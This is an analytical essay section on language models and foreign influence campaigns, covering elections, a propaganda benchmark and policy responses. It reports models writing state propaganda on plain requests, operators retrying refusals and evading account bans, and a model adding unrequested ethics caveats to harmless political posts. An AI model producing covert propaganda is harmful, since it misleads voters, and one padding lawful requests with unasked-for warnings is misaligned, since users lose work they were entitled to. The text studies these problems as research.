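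### The elections that people cite

Warnings about AI and democracy usually point to a handful of elections. Language models played a small known part in most of them.

| Election | What happened | Known role of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2023 | Both main presidential campaigns published AI-generated images | Little, and mostly labelled or obviously artificial material |
| Slovakia, 2023 | A fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing election fraud spread two days before the vote | None known, the recording imitated a voice |
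| New Hampshire primary, 2024 | Up to 20,000 voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote | None known, and an American consultant was behind the calls |
| India, 2024 | Parties used AI for translation and for videos of politicians, some of them dead | Some translation, much of it open |
| Romania, 2024 | The Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election | None shown in the intelligence the government released |

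Romania is the most serious case, because a court cancelled a national vote after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate sympathetic to Russia, unexpectedly came first. Documents the president declassified described coordinated TikTok accounts and payments to influencers. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of the governing parties, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The case shows how much a platform's recommendations and undisclosed payments can matter, but provides almost no evidence about machine-written text.

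In Slovakia, the candidate in the fake recording lost. Researchers quoted by Simon and Altay think the distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia that were already widespread there explain both the result and the recording's popularity. Biden won the New Hampshire primary, so if the calls there were meant to hurt him, they failed. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* notes that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in 2024.

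Counts of AI-generated material in that year's elections were also low. The institute found 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. In the United States, about 6% of the misleading items that the News Literacy Project collected involved AI.

These counts are better evidence about deepfakes than about language models, because investigators can often recognise a cloned voice or a picture with distorted hands, but not a short comment that a model wrote. A model could have written many of the ordinary false posts in the same collections without anyone noticing.

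Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as discrepancies in the polls. This seems wrong, because voters who had changed their minds would tell pollsters their new choice, and the polls would match the result. Their stronger evidence is that AI was not widely used to persuade voters, and that ordinary campaigning has long been found to have small effects.

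### The sceptics and the cost of alarm

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued against alarm in 2023, on the grounds that producing more false stories would change little unless more people wanted to read them. They argued that such stories were already plentiful online and easy to produce, yet most people read very few. Those who read many usually sought them out because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans.

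They also calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news before people consumed as much of one as the other. The multiples are this large because people consume so little misinformation. If it makes up 1% of someone's news, it has to grow about a hundredfold, and if it makes up 5%, about twentyfold. But misinformation can do harm long before it makes up half of what people read, since one invented story about a candidate shortly before an election may matter more than a year of fabricated celebrity news.

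The argument about demand also applies better to a website full of conspiracy theories, which readers have to seek out, than to an invented journalist in a newspaper they already read or a fake neighbour in a local group. Readers of the newspaper and members of the group weren't looking for foreign propaganda. Much of this propaganda isn't false, so studies of misinformation can miss it.

In a footnote to their 2023 article, Simon, Altay and Mercier called the idea of chatbots forming relationships with people in order to mislead them "entirely speculative", but operators have since used chatbots for conversations of this kind. The article's larger claim, that reaching people is harder than writing for them, has held up much better. They limited that claim to rich democracies with competitive media and allowed that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

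The dispute has since moved from whether models can produce propaganda to how good it is and what it achieves. In *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger. Researchers had also expected AI to make the campaigns more sophisticated, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call the material "AI slop" in their subtitle. DiResta thinks AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, though in October 2026 she still considered the effect on public opinion unsettled. Both views of quality could be right, since some operators edit carefully and others publish whatever the model produces.

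Exaggerating the threat can do damage, because an operator who can't persuade American voters still gains something if their politicians say he did. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump had won legitimately may then have made people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This is a hypothesis, and Trump's repeated claims are a more direct cause of the doubts about 2020.

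General warnings about AI may also fail to protect people. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 participants read a misleading AI-generated article. The article influenced their reasoning regardless of whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. Warning participants beforehand that AI was an unreliable source made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims afterwards significantly reduced its influence.

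## What can open societies do without closing themselves?

Correcting a false claim helps readers who see the correction, but by then the propaganda has usually reached people. Model providers, chatbot makers, platforms and governments can act earlier. Most of their options put some lawful speech at risk, and propagandists have found ways around many of them.

### Refusals and bans

A provider can train its model to refuse propaganda and can close the accounts of people who ask for it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 models from eight providers respond to such requests. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media, covert sites and officials' accounts. It extracts the claims, and a model rates how much harm each would do if it were false and many people believed it. The benchmark uses 50 harmful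 claims a week and leaves out any that a fact-check rates as true.

Each model gets four requests per claim. They range from a plain request for a social media post to one that casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None mentions propaganda or the claim's origin. Another model then judges whether the answer repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. Models complied most often with the plain request, so an operator needs no special skill.

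The share of answers that do neither is the "integrity score", which ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The score differs from a refusal rate because it also counts posts that tone down or drop the claim, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% while writing a post every time.

Quelle and colleagues also asked the models for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented facts that the Chinese government dislikes. The table shows what share of each kind of claim some of the models repeated without weakening it.

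| Model | State claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku scored well partly because it is generally cautious about politics. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as weakening them. Kimi K3 scored well partly because of censorship. Its provider blocked 55 of 200 requests about the China-critical facts before the model could answer. A regulator that rewarded only the headline score would therefore reward models that avoid politics or censor it.

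Refusals can also affect people with no connection to a foreign state. Quelle and colleagues' definition of an information operation covers slanted opinions and predictions as well as falsehoods, and one of their examples is the claim that Ukraine cannot win the war. Many Europeans and Americans sincerely believe this, and a model that refused to write it for a Russian operator would also refuse to write it for them.

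Refusals alone are a weak barrier. When ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese user with a plan against Takaichi, the user went ahead without it. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, an operator would get a usable post from Haiku after about 11 attempts, at almost no cost. But those attempts also give the provider 11 chances to notice the account. After a ban, Anthropic builds automatic detectors from the operator's behaviour and passes identifying details to other companies. Operators respond by going through outside services that hide their addresses, and one operator was preparing a course to teach his methods.

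Neither measure affects someone running an open-weight model privately. Gemma 4 31B, the model used in the simulated campaign with 10,000 civilians, repeated most of the state claims even without retraining. So did Ministral 3B (88%), which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Democracies could forbid their own companies to release such models, but existing copies and Chinese models would remain available. A ban would also take a useful tool from researchers and from people in closed countries, who can run a downloaded model without a censor seeing their questions.

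Account bans are still worthwhile because they keep operators off some of the best models. They may be even more valuable as evidence, since much of what the public knows about these campaigns comes from accounts that providers caught.

### What chatbots cite

Chatbot makers can give less weight to state outlets and known fake sites in search results. But lists of such sites go out of date quickly, and other websites repost the same articles, as when ChatGPT cited RT through a site in Azerbaijan.

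Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations article on the Talarico video that chatbots tell users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. Such warnings suit data voids, and nobody has to decide in advance which side is right. But a true scandal may also have only one source on its first day, so the same warning would appear next to genuine reporting.

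Labels for state media would help readers judge a citation, provided they are based on who controls an outlet rather than who funds it. In April 2023 Twitter labeled NPR, an editorially independent American broadcaster that receives a little public money, "state-affiliated", the term it used for RT. NPR left the platform, and Twitter soon dropped all such labels. NewsGuard found that likes and reposts for a group of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts rose 70% over the next three months. But Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended some of these accounts, so the rise can't be attributed to the missing labels alone.

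Providers should also audit their chatbots in more than one language. InfoOps Bench tests only English, but Waight and colleagues found slants in Chinese that an English test would miss. Their method of asking the same question in two languages and comparing the answers blind would suit a regular audit. Unlike China's mandatory tests, it doesn't require an official list of correct answers. It would miss a falsehood that a chatbot repeats in every language, and some differences are legitimate because readers in different countries need different context. Asking 100 questions in 38 languages would produce 3,800 answers, and comparing them would be inexpensive if a model did the first pass and people checked a sample.

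### Accounts and identities

Meta's 2018 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which Kunst and colleagues quote, covers groups that work together "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". A rule like this restricts free speech fairly little, because the platform can apply it without judging whether a post is true or whom it favours.

Fake-account campaigns are difficult to counter because of their volume. According to Saab, the German foreign ministry found more than 50,000 fake X accounts in a Russian network between December 2023 and January 2024. They posted over a million German-language messages in a month, or roughly 20 per account. Accounts that post so little are disposable, so removing one after it has posted costs the operator almost nothing. The platform has to catch them early or make new ones more expensive.

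*Proof of personhood* aims to make fake accounts more expensive. An issuer, such as a government or a company that scans irises, checks that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, and gives them a digital credential. Cryptography lets a platform confirm that an account holder has a credential and hasn't already used it there, without learning who the person is. If a platform allowed only one account per person, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need about 1,000 people.

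There is little evidence on how well such credentials would work against a state. People could rent out their credentials, and a government that issues them could give its own operators as many as they needed. Platforms would then have to distrust some governments' credentials, and ordinary citizens of those countries would suffer. Dissidents would also have to trust the system to keep their names secret, and China's real-name registration gives them good reason to hesitate.

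A credential also would not expose supporters who post an app's messages from their own accounts. Kunst and colleagues point out that rules that depend on distinguishing people from bots, including the EU's AI Act, miss these campaigns because a real person approves every post. They propose treating the companies that coordinate such posts like political action committees, American campaign groups that must disclose their donors. The duty to disclose would fall on the organiser, and individuals could still post what they like. A company working for a domestic party might comply, but a front for a foreign government would have no reason to register.

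Labels showing an account's country are simpler. Instagram's information page publicly listed the account of "Ervin B. Hoskins", the supposed American journalist, as based in Iran. X began showing accounts' countries in November 2025, and users quickly found popular accounts about American politics that were apparently run from abroad. Such labels can be wrong for travellers and people who use VPNs, and an operator who uses a VPN may get a label that matches the account's false identity.

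### Exposure, rules and bans in Europe

France created VIGINUM in 2021 to investigate foreign interference online. It works from publicly available material and has no power to remove anything. Before it calls something foreign digital interference, it looks for misleading content, artificial distribution, a foreign actor and potential harm to the country's fundamental interests. These criteria exclude French citizens who merely agree with Moscow.

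VIGINUM's best-known case also shows the limits of public exposure. In February 2024 the agency exposed 193 sites belonging to what became known as the Pravda network, but the network kept growing. Sites that automatically republish state media have no reputation to lose. Exposure should do more damage to a false front like the Burke Institute, which needs editors and experts to take it seriously.

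The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the union to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under these duties in December 2024, over Romania's annulled election. The act does not make propaganda illegal, so it interferes less with speech than a ban would. But "risk to public debate" is vague, and a cautious company may remove lawful posts to avoid a dispute with the regulator.

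The newer European Democracy Shield is mostly about cooperation. Its European Centre for Democratic Resilience runs crisis exercises and works on shared methods for detecting manipulation. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up democratic resilience drive, extending it to candidate nations* (2026) reports that Ukraine, Moldova and other candidate countries may now take part. The European Commission's *The Centre opens a call for independent stakeholders* (2026) invites outside organisations to apply by 17 January 2027 to join a platform for fact-checkers, researchers and media groups. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026), the platform is expected to start work in spring 2027, so it is too early to judge.

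TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), a brief from a network of European research institutes, warns that illiberal politicians could take over the Centre. The same risk applies to anything a government builds to identify manipulation, since a later government could use it to label its critics as manipulators.

Open societies can go further and impose sanctions. In December 2025 the EU froze the assets of 12 people it accused of information manipulation or cyberattacks for Russia, and banned them from travelling in the union. One was John Mark Dougan, the man behind CopyCop, who lives in Moscow and is probably little affected. Another was Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss army officer living in Brussels, whom the EU called a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. An asset freeze makes ordinary life very hard for someone living in the EU, and governments impose it without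 a trial. Sanctioning the organiser of fake news sites is much easier to defend than sanctioning a commentator who speaks under his own name.

The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July. The ban works best on television, where a few cable and satellite companies control distribution. Online, copies of the outlets' articles still reach chatbots.

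American courts would probably not allow an equivalent ban. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign "communist political propaganda", including the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law added friction, in Roberts's sense, rather than banning the material, but the court still found that it violated Americans' right to receive it.

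### The American reversal

The United States had built several units to detect and expose foreign influence, two of them during President Trump's first term. His second administration closed or cut all four units in the table.

| Unit | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated foreign operations and warned platforms about them | Dissolved in February 2025 |
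| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Countered foreign propaganda | Mandate lapsed in December 2024, successor office closed in April 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Assessed intelligence on foreign influence and helped warn the public | Scaled back from August 2025, work moved to other offices |
| Election teams at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Advised local election officials and passed on warnings | Staff put on leave in February 2025, election work paused |

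The memo that dissolved the FBI unit also told prosecutors to bring foreign-influence charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Lawfare. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce by July 2026. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from the agency. In earlier federal elections, CISA ran a war room to share information with the states. It was set to be largely absent on election day in 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

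The main argument for the cuts is that the agencies put pressure on lawful speech. CISA had passed posts with false information about voting to social media companies, and a company that the government can regulate or prosecute may treat a polite warning as an order. According to Newsday, the Global Engagement Center sometimes named American websites and accounts that it thought were amplifying misinformation. Two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued over the center's support for organisations that rate news sites, including NewsGuard and GDI. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the center's successor office, the plaintiffs' lawyers at NCLA treated his explanation as an admission in *Sec’y of State Marco Rubio Admits State Dept. Part of Censorship Industrial* (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant,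 since other agencies do some of the same work.

Opponents of the cuts reject the charges of censorship and redundancy. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), senators call the claim that the State Department office tried to censor conservatives a "baseless conspiracy theory". CNN (2026) reports that CISA flagged posts at the urging of election officials from both parties. More than a dozen current and former officials told CNN they were concerned about the cuts, and some argued that the government could have trimmed the programmes without abolishing them. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disputed in Newsday that the intelligence centre's work was redundant.

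The courts have not settled whether officials coerced the platforms. The Supreme Court dismissed the main case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that gave them standing to sue. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that permanently bars CISA and two health authorities from coercing social media companies to remove content, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The administration that made this deal already agreed with the plaintiffs, so the settlement is not a finding that coercion took place.

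The settlement suggests a narrower remedy than closure. A government can bar its officials from pressing for the removal of Americans' posts and still let them investigate foreign accounts. When it settled a similar case in May, the Justice Department (2026) said the right answer to speech one dislikes "is more speech". Publicly identifying a foreign operation fits that principle because it removes nothing. Before the 2024 election, the intelligence centre helped turn secret information about fake Russian videos of voter fraud into public warnings within days.

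Some critics doubt that free speech was the motive. The Internet Governance Project (2025) argues that the administration has only changed whom it represses, and points to foreign students and critics of Israel. Sullum (2025), in *Marco Rubio Brags About Defending Freedom of Speech While Eagerly Undermining It*, supports ending the department's campaign against disinformation but objects to Rubio's attempts to deport activists for their opinions. The administration has been inconsistent, but we can't infer from this whether the offices it closed had overstepped.

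The dispute has also reached Europe. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States over alleged censorship of Americans. The five include a former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act and the head of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI).

Nobody has measured how the cuts affected the midterms. Some capacity remained, and KEYT (2026) reports that the National Security Agency named an official to lead its election work. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, describes weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Private researchers traced the Talarico video, and two Democratic politicians prominently blamed Russia for the celebrity deepfakes. A Republican voter could dismiss that accusation much more easily than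 a joint statement from agencies under a Republican president.

### Getting information in

Defending open societies doesn't address censorship in China, Russia and Iran, where people still can't easily read foreign news. Open societies can try to change that with broadcasting and anti-censorship tools, which don't restrict anyone's speech. The main risk with a state-funded station is that it becomes propaganda itself, so its editors need independence from the government that pays them.

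Different tools get around different kinds of blocking. A VPN works until the censor recognises its traffic. Snowflake, part of the Tor anonymity network, sends a user's traffic through the browsers of volunteers abroad and makes it resemble a video call. The volunteers come and go, so the censor has no fixed list of addresses to block. Neither tool works when a state cuts its internet connections to other countries, as Iran did. Satellite internet can still work, but Iran has criminalised using Starlink terminals and can jam their signals. Toosheh, a service for Iranians, hides files in a satellite television signal. Viewers record the channel and extract the files with an app, so they never send anything the state could trace.

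The United States has been the main funder of this work, largely through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit. In March 2025 the government ordered cuts to Voice of America and Radio Free Asia and tried to end the fund's grant, and the fund had to sue for its money. Other democracies could also pay for tools and stations, so that both depend less on the result of a single election.

More access to uncensored news won't by itself produce many more readers. In Chen and Yang's experiment, Beijing students with a free tool for bypassing censorship mostly ignored foreign news until newsletters and quizzes gave them a reason to look. Russians now download VPNs to keep using WhatsApp and Instagram. A sensible funder would support tools that work well for chat and video, because people will keep those installed, and would put interesting journalism where their users can find it.

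Open societies can also improve chatbots' answers, which free articles from state media already shape in some languages. Funding independent journalism in Chinese, Russian and Persian that is free to read would serve human readers and give developers better training data. An open-weight model trained on this text would still work during an internet shutdown, but it would have no information about current events such as protests.

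### Reciprocal market access

Some people want to use access to open markets as leverage. Under strict reciprocity, a Chinese app or news organisation could operate in the United States only if China admitted its American counterparts. Tim Wu made this case in a 2020 newspaper article, arguing that a ban on TikTok was overdue because China had blocked foreign apps for years while its own companies enjoyed open markets abroad. That year, two Republican members of Congress asked Twitter to remove Chinese officials from the site, which their government blocks in China.

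The unfairness is real, but past retaliation has had discouraging results. In March 2020 the United States limited the number of Chinese citizens whom several Chinese state outlets could employ there. China, which had already expelled three *Wall Street Journal* reporters, responded by expelling American journalists who worked for three major newspapers, and readers lost some of the best reporting from inside the country. In June 2024 Russia blocked 81 European media outlets after the EU banned four more Russian ones. A government that wants to keep foreign reporting out loses little in such an exchange, and it can use the other side's restrictions as an excuse for its own.

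Reciprocity would also do little against covert campaigns, because an operator with a fake account on X doesn't need a licence or a subsidiary. The Supreme Court upheld the American law that forced a sale of TikTok's US business on the basis of the data the app collected, and China's blocking of American apps played no part in its reasoning. Reciprocity makes more sense as trade policy. The United States has listed China's internet filtering as a trade barrier since 2016. A government could demand access for cloud services or app stores in return for similar access, without deciding what its own citizens may read.

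### Covert operations in return

Democracies have run covert propaganda before, and there is an argument for doing it again. If a state blocks every openly foreign source, someone posing as a local may be the only outsider its people hear. The threat of retaliation might also make that state more cautious.

The known covert campaigns aimed at closed societies mostly drew few readers, and they did not stop hostile states from running their own. If a government catches one fake dissident, it can more plausibly call the real ones foreign agents, and police may then treat them as such. Platforms would also find it harder to remove Russian or Chinese networks on neutral grounds if they were protecting American ones.

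A government can act secretly against foreign propaganda without deceiving the public. Weeks before the 2024 election, the US military's Cyber Command attacked at least two Russian companies that were publishing invented stories for American voters, according to CNN. In one case it planned to knock out servers in a European country. The Russians kept producing material until election day, though a person briefed on the operation said it slowed them down. An attack like this doesn't mislead readers about who is talking to them, but it silences someone else's speech and may involve computers on an ally's territory, so it needs legal oversight.

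Tools for evading censorship can also be judged by whether they deceive the reader. A mirror site that carries a banned newspaper under its own name deceives only the censor, while a network of invented Iranians deceives the reader. In Farrell and Schneier's theory, autocracies are vulnerable when people learn how many others share their discontent. People could learn this from an honest, openly broadcast opinion poll, but invented protesters would make the real number harder to know.
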